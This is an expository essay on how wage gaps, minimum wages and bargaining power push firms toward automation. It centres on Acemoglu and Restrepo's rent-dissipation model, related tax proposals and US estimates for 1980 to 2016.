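# Wage gaps, minimum wages and bargaining power as causes of automation

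## When a firm replaces a worker with a machine

Automation is the transfer of a task from workers to machines or software. A firm deciding whether to automate compares the cost of the machine with the wage it would otherwise pay. The cost to the economy of using a worker, however, is the value of what that worker would earn or produce in the best alternative use of the time, which economists call the opportunity cost of labour. Competition tends to keep wages close to this opportunity cost, since a firm that pays less than its workers could get elsewhere loses them, and a firm that pays more has a reason to cut wages. But minimum wages, union contracts, licensing rules and some employers' own practices can hold a wage above the opportunity cost. A firm may then buy a machine for work that a person would have done at a lower cost to the economy. Economists have debated since at least the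 1930s how wages affect the choice of machines.

In this literature, a task is a piece of work that a worker can do, or that a machine can do if the technology exists. Most jobs contain several tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give the example of a taxi driver, who drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects fees. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, though the driver may lose the whole job. Factory robots began to take over welding and painting in the 1980s and 1990s, and office software took over much clerical work. Improving a machine that already does a task, such as an automatic drill, is not automation in this sense, because no task moves from a worker to a machine.

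The gap between the wage a firm must pay for a task and the worker's opportunity cost is the wage wedge. Seen from the worker's side, the same gap is a worker rent: pay above what the same worker could get elsewhere, after allowing for how pleasant or dangerous the job is. (The word has nothing to do with housing. Economists use "rent" for any payment beyond what it takes to keep someone or something in its present use.)

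A worker can earn high pay without earning a rent. A surgeon earns a great deal but could earn about as much at another hospital, so the surgeon's opportunity cost is high too. Extra pay for an unpleasant or risky job, called a compensating differential, makes up for the job's drawbacks and leaves the worker no better off than in a safer or more pleasant job at lower pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, exclude both kinds of pay from their definition of rents. Measuring rents requires the same exclusions, which are hard to make because payroll data show wages but not the reasons for them.

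### A worked example

Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour for a task and could earn $20 in their best alternative job, which is about as safe and pleasant. The wedge between the two wages is $7. A machine can do the task equally well, and could cost $18, $24 or $30 for each hour of labour it replaces, including purchase, power and maintenance spread over its life.

| Machine's cost per hour | Firm's gain if it automates | Worker's loss | Net effect on the economy |
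|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | +$9 | −$7 | +$2 |
| $24 | +$3 | −$7 | −$4 |
| $30 | −$3 | −$7 | −$10 |

If the machine costs $18 per hour of labour it replaces, the firm automates and the economy gains $2, because $18 of resources frees an hour of labour worth $20 elsewhere. At $30, the firm keeps the worker, which is also best for the economy. At $24, the firm buys the machine because it saves $3 an hour, but the economy loses $4, because $24 of resources goes to free an hour of labour worth $20.

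The wedge changes the decision only when the machine's cost lies between $20 and $27. Below $20, the firm would automate even if it could hire at the worker's opportunity cost, and above $27 it would not automate. A large wedge therefore does no harm of this kind if no machine's cost is in that range, but a small wedge can matter a lot in a trade where many machines roughly break even.

The firm's $3 saving is real, and in a competitive industry customers may get much of it through lower prices, but it is smaller than the worker's loss. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu on the difference between profit and output: "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." The wage gap in the example is realistic. A wage of $27 is 35 per cent above $20, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the average gap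 was about that size in the jobs that American workers lost to automation between 1980 and 2016.

The example assumes that the displaced worker moves straight into the $20 job. If the worker is unemployed for months first, the economy gets less than $20 for each freed hour and loses more. The example also assumes that the machine's price equals its cost to society. A tax break for equipment, for instance, would let the firm pay less than that cost.

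The conclusion about the $24 machine would reverse if the extra $7 were a compensating differential, which only makes up for working in fumes. The worker would then lose nothing by moving to a clean job at $20. Using that worker in the fumes would cost society the full $27, counting the discomfort, so the machine would save $3 an hour.

### Where wedges come from

A minimum wage is the simplest source of a wage gap, because the law forbids a firm to pay less than the floor, even to someone whose next best option is worth less. A union contract can have the same effect through the threat of a strike. Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, likened the extra pay to Danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to keep Viking raiders away, because the employer concedes it to avoid a stoppage that would cost more. Licensing rules reserve certain work for permit holders, which limits how many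 people can compete for it and lets the holders earn more than they could in other work.

Firms also create wedges without outside pressure. A firm may pay an efficiency wage, which is above the going rate, when managers cannot easily check how hard people work, so that employees have something to lose if it dismisses them. Norms about fair pay can also hold wages up. Hicks noted that workers become attached to a particular rate because employers elsewhere grant it or because they once earned it. Monopsony, an employer's power to set wages, can also make firms favour machines, because each extra hire then costs the firm more than that worker's wage.

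### Scarce labour is a different case

A wage can be high because workers are hard to find. Suppose the worker in the example earns $27 because half a dozen other employers would pay $27 too. The firm makes the same comparison as before and buys the $24 machine. This time the economy gains $3 an hour, because the freed labour is worth $27 elsewhere. The opportunity cost of the labour has risen with the wage, so there is no wedge between them.

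Much of the history of mechanisation concerns scarcity of this sort. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that scarce labour gave nineteenth-century American manufacturers a stronger motive than their British rivals to replace workers with machines. Robert Allen has made a similar case for eighteenth-century Britain, where the spinning jenny spread quickly while producers in France and India, who paid lower wages, were slow to adopt it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that in a fully competitive economy, Habakkuk's account implies that both America and Britain chose correctly. Machines that were profitable in America only because labour was scarce there would have lowered output in Britain, where it was less scarce.

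In *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, Joseph Stiglitz objects to talk of labor shortages and high wages. In standard theory supply equals demand, so there are no shortages, and it is unclear what a "high" wage means. One answer is that, for judging whether automation is wasteful, a wage is too high when it exceeds what the same worker could get elsewhere, whatever its level in dollars. This comparison is hard to make in practice. Someone who sees wages rise and robots arrive in the same town has to know why wages rose to tell whether labor became scarce or wages were pushed above what workers could get elsewhere.

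### Three questions that the debate often merges

People who argue about wages and machines may disagree about whether higher wages cause more automation, whether that automation is wasteful, or whether it lowers employment. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Higher wages often lead firms to use more machines, but they also cut profits. Hicks described an employer whose plant is wearing out after a forced pay rise. The employer may replace it with equipment that needs less labour, or may put the money into other businesses instead, in which case jobs disappear without being automated. Acemoglu found that the effect of scarce labour on innovation depends on how new technology changes the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. Scarcity encourages innovation if technology lowers the marginal product and discourages it if technology raises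 it. Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology raises it. Machines that take over workers' tasks tend to lower it, so the idea that dearer labour leads to more machines has its strongest theoretical support in the case of automation.

In the simple case, the cost band shows whether automation is wasteful, but inventions complicate this. Whoever develops a new machine usually captures only part of its value, so the market may supply too little new technology, and a wage floor that prompts more of it could do some good. Acemoglu works through a small model in which a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 units. Employment falls by almost half, from 1/64 to 1/125 of a unit, and an index of how far technology has shifted tasks from labour to capital rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output in such a model can fall because fewer people work, or rise if the gain from better technology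 is large enough. This seriously qualifies the claim that wedges always make automation wasteful, though it applies much more to inventing machines than to buying one already on the market.

Whether automation is wasteful is a separate question from whether it reduces employment. The $24 machine wastes $4 an hour even if the displaced worker starts the $20 job the next morning, while the $18 machine removes the same job and wastes nothing. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2025 model, everyone who wants work finds it, and automation can still reduce output. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that automation may reduce the demand for labour even as it raises productivity, while the creation of new tasks for people pushes demand back up. More automation therefore need not mean fewer jobs overall.

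The effect of a wage rule also depends on how widely it applies. Hicks reasoned that if it covers a few industries, the people it shuts out will eventually find other work, and the lasting harm is that their jobs are worse than the ones they might have had. If it covers nearly the whole economy, there may be too few uncovered jobs for them, and unemployment persists until the general level of wages catches up. He also argued that a firm with plant already in place can do little at first, so most of the job losses come years later, when the plant needs replacing. By then people blame "labour-saving machinery" and forget the pay rise. A study that follows firms for only a year or two after a wage increase could therefore miss many of the job losses.

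### From Hicks to the task models

Hicks observed that most important inventions seemed to save labour, while clear cases of inventions that saved capital, such as wireless, were hard to find. He doubted that physics or engineering could explain the imbalance. He argued that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is "a spur to invention", leading inventors to look for ways to use less of whichever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for several centuries, so inventors had tried to save labour. Hicks called the results induced inventions. He distinguished them from autonomous inventions, which arise from the progress of science and which there is no particular reason to expect to save labour rather than capital, or the reverse.

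Most induced inventions did not worry him much. Many are methods that would not have been profitable at the old wage, and these merely help the economy adjust to the new one. He thought the only serious threat to workers' total earnings came from a rarer kind, methods that would have been profitable even at the old wage if anyone had thought to look for them.

That argument concerns wages that rise because capital is plentiful relative to labour. Hicks discussed wages held above the competitive level in separate chapters, where he came close to the modern idea of a wedge. As firms replaced their plant, he wrote, more and more high-wage workers would lose their jobs and be "driven to seek work at lower wages elsewhere". He largely dismissed the hope that expensive labour does good by forcing employers to modernise. Such reorganisation, he argued, tends to save labour and does little to raise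 the value of an extra worker.

Hicks treated labour and capital as aggregates, which makes it hard to say which jobs a machine will take. Task models instead treat output as the product of many tasks, each of which a firm assigns to a worker or a machine. Nakamura and Zeira trace the first such model to the economist David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, used the idea in a theory of growth and concluded that only countries with high productivity adopt technologies that save labour but require more capital. Elsewhere, wages are too low for the machine to save money. In the same model, automation raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks, which pushes up wages and makes the next machine worth buying.

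Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo took up this approach in a series of papers in the later 2010s and added a steady supply of new tasks for people. Economists have since used task models to study which tasks firms automate first. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) describe an economy in which firms automate tasks of middling complexity but keep workers on the simplest ones because their pay is low. A minimum wage makes that pattern less likely, so it can change which tasks firms automate as well as how many.

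The basic versions of these models usually assume a competitive labour market. Nakamura and Zeira, for example, assume that all markets are perfectly competitive. Under that assumption, the wage equals the worker's opportunity cost, and the band between $20 and $27 disappears. Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped the assumption in their 2025 paper and gave each task its own wedge between the wage and the opportunity cost.

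## Why automation goes first to tasks that pay above the worker's alternative

The worked example covered one firm's choice about a $24 machine. In their 2025 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo model a whole economy in which firms make that choice for every task. They find that firms have the strongest reason to automate the tasks with the largest wedges. Workers who lose those tasks move to jobs that pay less, which they call rent dissipation. This loss can cancel some or all of the savings from the machines.

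### How firms assign tasks

The model sorts workers into groups by traits such as education, age and sex. Each group has a base wage, which its members earn in tasks that pay no rent. In other tasks the firm must pay more:

wage in a task = w × µ

Here w is the base wage and µ (mu) is a rent factor of at least 1. If µ is 1.35, the task pays 35 per cent above the base wage, even though the people who do it are no better at their work than the rest of the group. More people want such jobs than firms will hire. In the model, workers get these jobs at random, and everyone else takes a lower-paid job. The base wage rises or falls until everyone has work.

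Firms compare the cost of labour and machines per unit of output. A worker who is paid w × µ an hour and makes ψ (the Greek letter psi) units an hour costs w × µ / ψ per unit, so someone who earns $27 an hour and makes three units an hour costs $9 a unit. A machine's cost per unit depends on its price and speed. The firm uses whichever is cheaper, except in tasks that no machine can do yet, which workers keep whatever their labour costs.

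High pay alone does not make a worker's tasks more likely to be automated. In an extension of the model, members of the same group differ in skill. Someone who produces twice as much as a colleague also earns twice as much, so the firm pays both the same per unit of output. Only the rent, the pay above the worker's alternative, makes one task more expensive than another for work of the same quality.

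### Which machines waste resources

Call the machine's cost per unit c. Acemoglu and Restrepo's second proposition identifies the tasks that firms automate wastefully as those for which

w × µ(this task) / ψ > c > w × µ(average) / ψ

where µ(average) is the average rent factor across the tasks that the group still does. The left half of the inequality means that the machine is cheaper than the worker for the firm. The right half means that it costs more than the economy would give up by using workers from the group instead.

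In the worked example, suppose the worker makes one unit an hour, so the left-hand term is $27 and the right-hand term is $20. The $24 machine satisfies both inequalities, since 27 > 24 > 20. The $18 machine fails the right-hand one, and the $30 machine fails the left-hand one.

In the proof, a few workers move into the automated task, drawn evenly from the group's other tasks. Moving an hour of work gives up $20 of output elsewhere but saves $24 on machines, for a gain of $4. The machine's cost is compared with the average wage because the workers come from both high-paying and low-paying jobs. If they came only from the worst-paid jobs, it would be compared with the lower base wage, and more machines would count as wasteful.

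The same proposition covers another inefficiency, which is that high-rent tasks have too few workers even without automation. A firm hires for a task until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage, so the last worker adds $27 an hour in a $27 task and $20 in a $20 task. Moving a worker from the $20 task to the $27 task would raise output by about $7 an hour, but no firm will do it, because the next hire would add slightly less than the $27 wage.

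### Why high-rent tasks go first

Acemoglu and Restrepo prove in their third proposition that the tasks firms choose to automate pay higher rents than the group's tasks in general, even when inventions are neutral. Inventions are neutral if new machines become available for high-rent and low-rent tasks in the same proportions, and how well machines or workers perform a task is unrelated to its rent. This assumption rules out the possibility that well-paid tasks disappear only because inventors happened to build machines for them.

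In a hypothetical group of workers, half the jobs pay $20 an hour and half pay $27. Machines become available for the same share of each kind of job, and their costs are spread evenly between $15 and $30 for each hour of labour they replace. Firms automate a job if the machine costs less than the wage, which is true for one-third of the $20 jobs that have a machine available and four-fifths of the $27 jobs that do. The $27 jobs therefore make up about 71 per cent of the jobs automated, although they were only half of the total.

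The result can still hold with some departure from neutrality. But if inventors concentrated heavily on low-rent tasks, those tasks could be automated first, because firms can only adopt machines that exist. The proposition concerns which available machines firms adopt and does not explain why inventors developed those machines.

### The U-shape in pay

If firms automate a group's high-rent jobs, pay within the group becomes more equal. In a group of ten workers, for example, four earn the base wage of $20, two earn $24, two earn $27 and two earn $30. Firms automate one of the $27 jobs and one of the $30 jobs, and both displaced workers move to $20 jobs. The table ranks the ten workers from lowest to highest paid, before and after automation, to show the unusual pattern of the change.

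| Rank in the group | Pay before | Pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | $24 | $20 | −$4 |
| 7 and 8 | $27 | $24 | −$3 |
| 9 | $30 | $27 | −$3 |
| 10 | $30 | $30 | 0 |

When plotted by rank, the changes in pay start at zero, dip in the middle and return to zero at the top. Each rank is a position in the pay order, and the worker who holds it can change. Only two workers took a pay cut, of $7 and $10, but the falls in the last column, counted once for each rank, also add up to $17. The depth of the dip therefore measures the rents the group has lost. If the base wage also fell, pay at every rank would fall by that percentage too, and the dip would remain.

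Pay recovers at the top only if machines cannot do some of the best-paid tasks; otherwise it would fall there too. If workers in the group differ in skill, the pattern also requires that automation not change their order by earnings.

Under rent dissipation, automation widens the pay gap between exposed groups and others but narrows the gaps within exposed groups. By contrast, economists have often described inequality as fractal, with technology widening gaps both between groups and within them. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat the U-shape as a sign of lost rents and look for it in American pay data. The U-shape alone does not prove that rents were lost, since a minimum wage, for example, can also hold up pay at the bottom while pay in the middle falls.

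### What automation adds to productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. For a single group of workers, and leaving aside its competition with other groups, the model gives the effect of a small amount of automation as

change in TFP = s × δ × R × π − s × δ × (R − 1)

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the share of the economy's output that the group receives in pay.
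- δ (delta) is the share of the group's employment that machines displace.
- R is the average rent factor in the automated tasks divided by the group's overall average.
- π (pi) is the proportion by which machines cut the cost of those tasks.

With several groups, one adds up the results for each.

The formula comes from tracing where productivity gains go. In the model, machines always cost the same to make, so any gain in productivity becomes higher average pay. Average pay is the base wage times the average rent factor, and automation changes both.

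The first term is the effect of cheaper production. The automated tasks accounted for a share s × δ × R of all costs, and machines save a proportion π of that. Competition passes the saving on to customers, which raises what the base wage can buy.

The average rent factor falls at the same time. If a share δ of the group leaves jobs that paid R times the average, the group's average rent falls by a proportion δ × (R − 1). Multiplying this by s gives the second term. For example, if machines displace a tenth of the group from jobs that paid 35 per cent above its average, average pay falls by 3.5 per cent through lost rents alone.

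The worked example gives the same answers as before. With pay of $27 against an alternative of $20, R is 1.35. A $24 machine saves $3 out of $27, or 11.1 per cent. The first term is then 1.35 × 0.111 = 0.15 and the second is 0.35, per hour displaced. The difference is −0.20, and a fifth of $20 is the $4 loss. An $18 machine saves a third of the cost, which gives 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, or the $2 gain. (The paper's exact definition of π also counts the extra use that firms make of a task once it is cheaper. With the parameter that the authors use, this raises the saving from the $24 machine to 11.4 per cent.)

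Total factor productivity (TFP) rises only if the cost saving exceeds (R − 1) / R, which is 26 per cent when R is 1.35. Suppose the group receives 60 per cent of output and loses a tenth of its work. If machines cut costs by 30 per cent, the gain is 2.4 per cent of output and the loss is 2.1 per cent, so TFP rises by 0.3 per cent. If they cut costs by 20 per cent, the gain is 1.6 per cent and TFP falls by about 0.5 per cent. A moderate error in estimating the rent or the saving can therefore make a TFP loss look like a gain, or the reverse.

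In a competitive labour market, R equals 1 and the second term is zero. Automation then always raises TFP and average pay, even if it lowers the wages of the workers whose tasks it takes over.

In the full model, groups of workers also compete for tasks. Displaced workers become cheaper to hire and take some tasks from other groups, which spreads part of the fall in base wages across the workforce. The exposed group bears the entire loss of rents, because that loss lowers its pay without making its members any cheaper to hire for other tasks.

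### Why losing well-paid jobs lowers efficiency

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result looks paradoxical, because it may seem that an economy should gain from eliminating jobs that pay more than necessary.

The rent itself, however, is a transfer. When a firm pays $27 an hour to someone who could earn $20 elsewhere, the extra $7 goes from the firm or its customers to the worker, and the economy uses up nothing. The economic loss comes from reduced hiring. Firms stop hiring when the next worker would add less than $27 an hour, so much work worth $21 or $25 an hour goes undone while people produce $20 an hour in other jobs. An efficient economy would employ more people in the high-rent task, but automation moves workers out of it and into jobs where an extra worker adds less.

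A tax on a good has a similar effect. If a product costs $20 to make and carries a $7 tax, some buyers will switch to an untaxed substitute that costs $24 to make. They save $3 each, but society spends $4 more to meet the same need, and the government loses the $7 in tax. In the labour market, the $7 is the worker's pay above their alternative, so the worker loses it when the firm automates.

Technical progress other than automation does not directly move workers out of jobs that pay above their alternative, so the whole cost saving is a gain. For example, a better copying machine replaces an older one, and a better tool lets the same worker do more of the same task.

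### Would workers not take a pay cut?

The argument depends on wages not falling when a machine becomes available. Suppose the firm is about to buy the $24 machine. The worker could offer to stay for $23, which is more than the $20 they could earn elsewhere and less than the machine costs the firm. If the firm accepted, the worker would keep the task and no resources would be wasted.

One reply is that the reasons for the wedge can also rule out the deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the rent factor from an efficiency-wage model, in which the firm has trouble checking whether people work. A shirker can earn some money on the side, equal to a fraction e of the base wage, and the firm catches shirkers with probability P. To make honest work worthwhile, it must pay a rent factor of

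µ = 1 + e × (1 − P) / P

If e is 0.35 and the firm catches half of all shirkers, µ is 1.35, and a base wage of $20 becomes $27. A worker may offer to stay for $23, but at that wage the worker would be better off shirking, so the firm has no reason to accept. Introducing a machine changes neither e nor P. In the bargaining version of the model, the wedge depends on the workers' bargaining power and the money the firm must spend before it can fill a position, and the machine doesn't change these either. The paper names one exception, efficient bargaining, in which the two sides settle pay and staffing together.

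They also point out that wasteful automation can happen even when wages adjust, as long as they don't adjust fully. If pay in the example can drop to $25 but no further, the firm will keep the worker when the machine costs $26, but will still buy a machine that costs $24. The firm then buys wasteful machines that cost between $20 and $25, instead of between $20 and $27.

Their last reply is that automation moved American workers out of jobs that paid well above their alternatives between 1980 and 2016, and that the workers would have stayed if wages had adjusted fully. This is good evidence that adjustment is incomplete. But it doesn't show how many other jobs survived because workers accepted less pay, and those cases would make the average gap between pay and workers' alternatives a poor guide to how much automation is wasteful.

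### When high pay makes up for a bad job

Compensating differentials are a harder problem because they lead firms to behave in the same way. In another extension, Acemoglu and Restrepo write the wage as w × µ × ζ, where ζ (zeta) is the compensating differential. Firms respond only to the total, so they have the same incentive to automate a task whether it pays 35 per cent extra because of a union or because of toxic fumes, though only automating the union task can be wasteful.

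Evidence that firms automate well-paid tasks is therefore not enough to show that they automate too much. A study must also show that the workers were better off in those tasks than in their next best job. Acemoglu and Restrepo try to subtract the part of pay that reflects working conditions, and they also look at how often people quit. Workers seldom leave a job that pays a rent, but they have no such reason to stay in one whose higher pay only compensates for its drawbacks.

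The proof for this version also assumes that rents and bad conditions are unrelated across the tasks that machines could take over. In some economies, the worst jobs might also pay the smallest rents, perhaps because the people in them have little power. Firms might then automate mainly unpleasant, low-rent work, and much of that automation would do good. The theory cannot settle whether this is so, because the answer depends on the particular jobs.

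### An earlier version of the idea

The same two economists had already argued in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) that firms may automate too much when wages exceed the opportunity cost of labour. In that paper's model of long-run growth, research can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people, and an inflated wage makes automation research too attractive relative to the alternative. The model has a single gap between the wage and the opportunity cost for labour as a whole, and the harm arises because some people end up without work.

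The 2025 model explains less about invention because it takes the arrival of new machines as given. Each task has its own wedge between pay and the worker's alternative, so the harm comes from people ending up in worse jobs rather than from unemployment. The model also makes predictions that can be checked in pay data, such as the U-shape, which a model with a single wage for everyone cannot produce.

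### Taxes on labour and machines

If firms automate too much because labour costs them more than it costs society, one remedy is to use the tax system to change what they pay. Taxes can also cause the problem, because a payroll tax raises the cost of employing someone without using up any resources. It therefore distorts the choice between workers and machines much as a wage above the worker's alternative does.

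*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of at least 25.5 per cent. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall up to the 2010s came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income sooner.

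Their model also has a wedge, which they set at 15 per cent for all tasks, the middle of the range of estimates of how much people permanently lose in earnings after losing a job. Because the wedge already discourages hiring, they conclude that labour should be taxed less than capital, at rates of 18 and 27 per cent respectively. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4 per cent. The welfare gain would be much smaller, at 0.38 per cent of consumption.

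In this model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1 per cent, at a cost of roughly $163,000 in lost revenue per job. The cost per job was this high partly because the cuts also encouraged more automation. A payroll tax cut that cost the same revenue would have raised employment by 3.6 per cent, at about $46,000 per job.

These figures depend on assumptions that are hard to test. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the supply of capital as about as responsive to taxes as the supply of labour, and assume that capital markets have no wedge. If capital had the same 15 per cent wedge, the gains in employment and welfare would be about half as large. The labour economist Lawrence Katz, in a comment published with their work, adds that capital moves easily between countries, so a higher American tax could drive away more of it than they allow for.

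If politics or capital flight rules out the best tax rates, the three economists propose an automation tax that would fall only on machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. With labour and capital taxes as they were in the 2010s, they put the best rate at about 10 per cent, so a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than that. Employment would rise by 1.1 per cent, and output net of depreciation would fall by only 0.1 per cent, because the machines prevented by the tax would have saved firms little money.

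Such a tax works best when the wedge is the same in every task. The $24 machine in the worked example cuts costs by 11.1 per cent, so the firm would still buy it despite the tax. Blocking every wasteful machine in that task would require a threshold of 26 per cent, but in a task without a wedge, that threshold would stop machines that cut costs by a quarter without reducing anyone's productivity. Differences between tasks also undermine the 2020 paper's finding that the best labour and capital taxes make an automation tax unnecessary. The paper notes that when frictions vary by task, restraining automation may be worthwhile even under those taxes.

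An ideal automation tax would therefore have to vary with the wedge in each task, which no tax authority can observe. Katz doubts that officials could manage even the simpler version. The tax code can treat software differently from buildings, but one program may help workers while another replaces them, and firms would relabel their purchases to get the lower rate. It is also hard to know in advance which machines are marginal. Katz suggests that self-driving lorries might at first save little and displace many drivers, but later lead to new roads, cheaper transport and new markets. Katz prefers subsidies, much like existing wage subsidies and training schemes, for workers at risk from automation.

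### Narrowing the wedge itself

The most direct remedy is to reduce the gap between the wage and the opportunity cost. If the firm in the worked example could hire at $20, it would turn down the $24 machine without any tax or subsidy. It would also hire more workers for the task, correcting the shortage there.

Cutting wages to prevent automation can make the economy more efficient and still leave nearly all the affected workers worse off, unless someone compensates them. Suppose 100 people earn $27 an hour and machines could do ten of their jobs for $24 an hour. Cutting everyone's pay to $20 would save the economy $40 an hour in unnecessary machinery. It would also take $7 an hour from each of the 100 workers, or $700 in all, whereas automation would have taken only $70. Employers and customers would get the money, and the ten workers would be no better off than if machines had replaced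 them.

Some ways of narrowing the gap are gentler. Cutting pay from $27 to $23 for only the ten threatened jobs would prevent their automation and leave those workers $3 an hour above their alternative. Where the gap exists because managers cannot see who is working, better monitoring narrows it. In the efficiency-wage formula above, catching 70 per cent of shirkers instead of half lowers the rent factor from 1.35 to 1.15. Better monitoring still lowers pay, and workers may dislike it.

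The gap can also narrow if training or stronger demand for labour gives workers better-paid alternatives. If the alternative to the $27 job paid $25 instead of $20, the firm would still buy the $24 machine. But the displaced worker would lose $2 an hour instead of $7, and the economy would gain $1 an hour from the purchase instead of losing $4.

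## Estimates of lost worker rents in the United States, 1980 to 2016

If firms automate high-rent tasks first, the workers most exposed to automation should have lost their better-paid jobs, and pay changes within their groups should follow a U-shape. Acemoglu and Restrepo test for both patterns in American data from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that the jobs lost to automation paid about 35 per cent more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, and that these lost rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gain from automation. Several tests produce broadly similar estimates of the rents, but the productivity figure depends heavily on an assumption about how much money the machines saved.

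### Measuring automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo have to infer which tasks American firms automated between 1980 and 2016, because no survey records this. They sort workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They measure pay using the 1980 census and the American Community Survey of 2015 to 2017. For each group, they estimate task displacement, the share of its work that machines took over.

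The estimates start from the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, in 49 industries. Automation lowers this share, but so do other things, so the estimates use only the part of each industry's fall that is predicted by its use of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These three measures account for about half of the differences between industries in how far the labour share fell. The method assumes that industries which bought more of this equipment did not also lose labour share for some other reason, such as import competition.

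Converting a lower labour share into a number of lost tasks requires two more assumptions, that machines cut costs by 30 per cent and that the automated jobs paid 1.35 times the average. Losing a well-paid job lowers the labour share more than losing an average one, so a higher assumed rent implies fewer lost jobs. Assuming the rent is somewhat circular, since the study sets out to measure it, but the effect is small. Assuming 1.20 instead of 1.35 would lower the 37 per cent estimate below to about 33 per cent. When the economists estimate the rent inside their full model instead of fixing it in advance, they get 35 per cent.

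Finally, they divide each industry's lost tasks among the groups that work there. They assume that firms automated only routine tasks and that all groups within an industry lost routine tasks at the same rate. Routine jobs are those in the top third of occupations by routine content in O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves.

Suppose automation cut an industry's labour share by 20 per cent. After the adjustments, machines took about 16 per cent of its tasks. A group whose members are 1.5 times as likely as the industry's average worker to do routine work would have lost 24 per cent of its tasks there. If a quarter of the group works in that industry and no other industry automates, the group's task displacement is 6 per cent.

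By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. An extra 10 percentage points of task losses was associated with a fall of about 19 per cent in a group's average pay relative to other groups, after controlling for education, sex and how well the group's industries did.

### Pay within exposed groups

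A competitive labour market could also produce that 19 per cent fall, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push down the base wage. To separate this effect from lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare workers at different points in their group's pay distribution. They use the fall in pay at the bottom to measure the fall in the base wage, and count any larger fall higher up as lost rents.

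For every 10 points of displacement, pay fell by about 16 to 17 per cent between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group. The largest falls, 25 to 30 per cent over most of the range, came between the 70th and 95th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, pay fell by about as much as at the bottom, giving the U-shape that the theory predicts.

The two economists estimate the rents by using pay at the 30th percentile as the base wage. With their full set of controls, 10 points of displacement lowered this base wage by 15.3 per cent and average pay by a further 3.7 per cent. If losing a tenth of a group's jobs cuts its average pay by an extra 3.7 per cent, those jobs must have paid about 37 per cent more than the group's average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this premium is wide, from about 15 to 59 per cent.

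Some of that extra pay may have made up for bad working conditions. A 1977 survey asked American workers about their hours, comfort, security and autonomy, whether their work felt meaningful, and whether they would take a pay cut for better conditions. Removing the part of pay that varies with these answers lowers the estimate to 28 per cent. The adjustment is rough because the survey is large enough only for industry averages. A welder and a clerk in the same industry get the same score, so extra pay for the welder's more dangerous work stays in the estimate.

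The estimate also depends on the choice of the 30th percentile. Using the 40th gives 41 per cent. Using the 20th gives 19 per cent, or 7 per cent after adjusting for job quality, and neither of these two figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Both control for how many of a group's members worked in manufacturing in 1980, which the economists regard as conservative because the loss of well-paid factory jobs is part of what they want to explain. Without that control, the two figures rise to 42 and 26 per cent.

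Minimum wages could also produce the dip, by holding up pay at the bottom of a group. Acemoglu and Restrepo check this by dropping groups whose average real wage was below $10 an hour in 1980, which raises the estimate from 37 to 44 per cent. The test removes only 40 of the 500 groups, and some low-paid people remain in the others. The dip also remains when they control for both the share of each group that earned less than the federal minimum of $3.10 in 1980 and the decline of unions in its industries. They think wage floors compressed pay more in 1980 than in 2016. If so, weaker floors would have let pay at the bottom fall further, making the dip in the middle harder to see.

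### Moves out of better-paid jobs

A more direct approach is to measure the rent in each kind of job and see whether exposed groups moved out of the high-rent ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo give every job a fixed rent and track how each group's working hours shifted between jobs from 1980 to 2016. They measure the rent in four ways:

- **Pay premiums.** They compare what members of the same group earned in 1980 across 49 industries and 300 occupations.
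- **Wage losses.** They use a survey of 37,355 people who lost a job between 1984 and 2022 and found another, and compare each person's pay before and after.
- **Moves to another employer.** Workers tend to stay in jobs that pay a rent, so a low rate of job changes suggests one.
- **Quits into unemployment.** The same reasoning applies to people who leave voluntarily without a new job.

The table shows these estimates alongside the one based on pay within groups. Each figure is the extra pay that the method implies for automated jobs.

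| Method | Estimated rent | After adjusting for job quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pay within groups | 37% | 28% |
| Pay premiums | 39% | 37% |
| Wage losses after losing a job | 20% | 19% |
| Moves to another employer | 28% | – |
| Quits into unemployment | 45% | – |

The quit rates also help separate rents from compensating differentials. Ten points of displacement moved workers into jobs where the monthly rate of moves to another employer was 0.15 percentage points higher. This would be odd if machines had mainly taken over unpleasant work. Estimating the size of the rents from quit rates is less reliable. In these data, a job with a rate one point lower pays 18.9 per cent more, so a rise of 0.15 points corresponds to a loss of about 2.8 per cent of the group's pay. Since that loss comes from a tenth of the group's jobs, those jobs must have paid about 28 per cent extra. The conversion again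 relies on pay premiums, although a separate published estimate of how quits respond to wages gives a similar figure of 31 per cent for both kinds of quit together.

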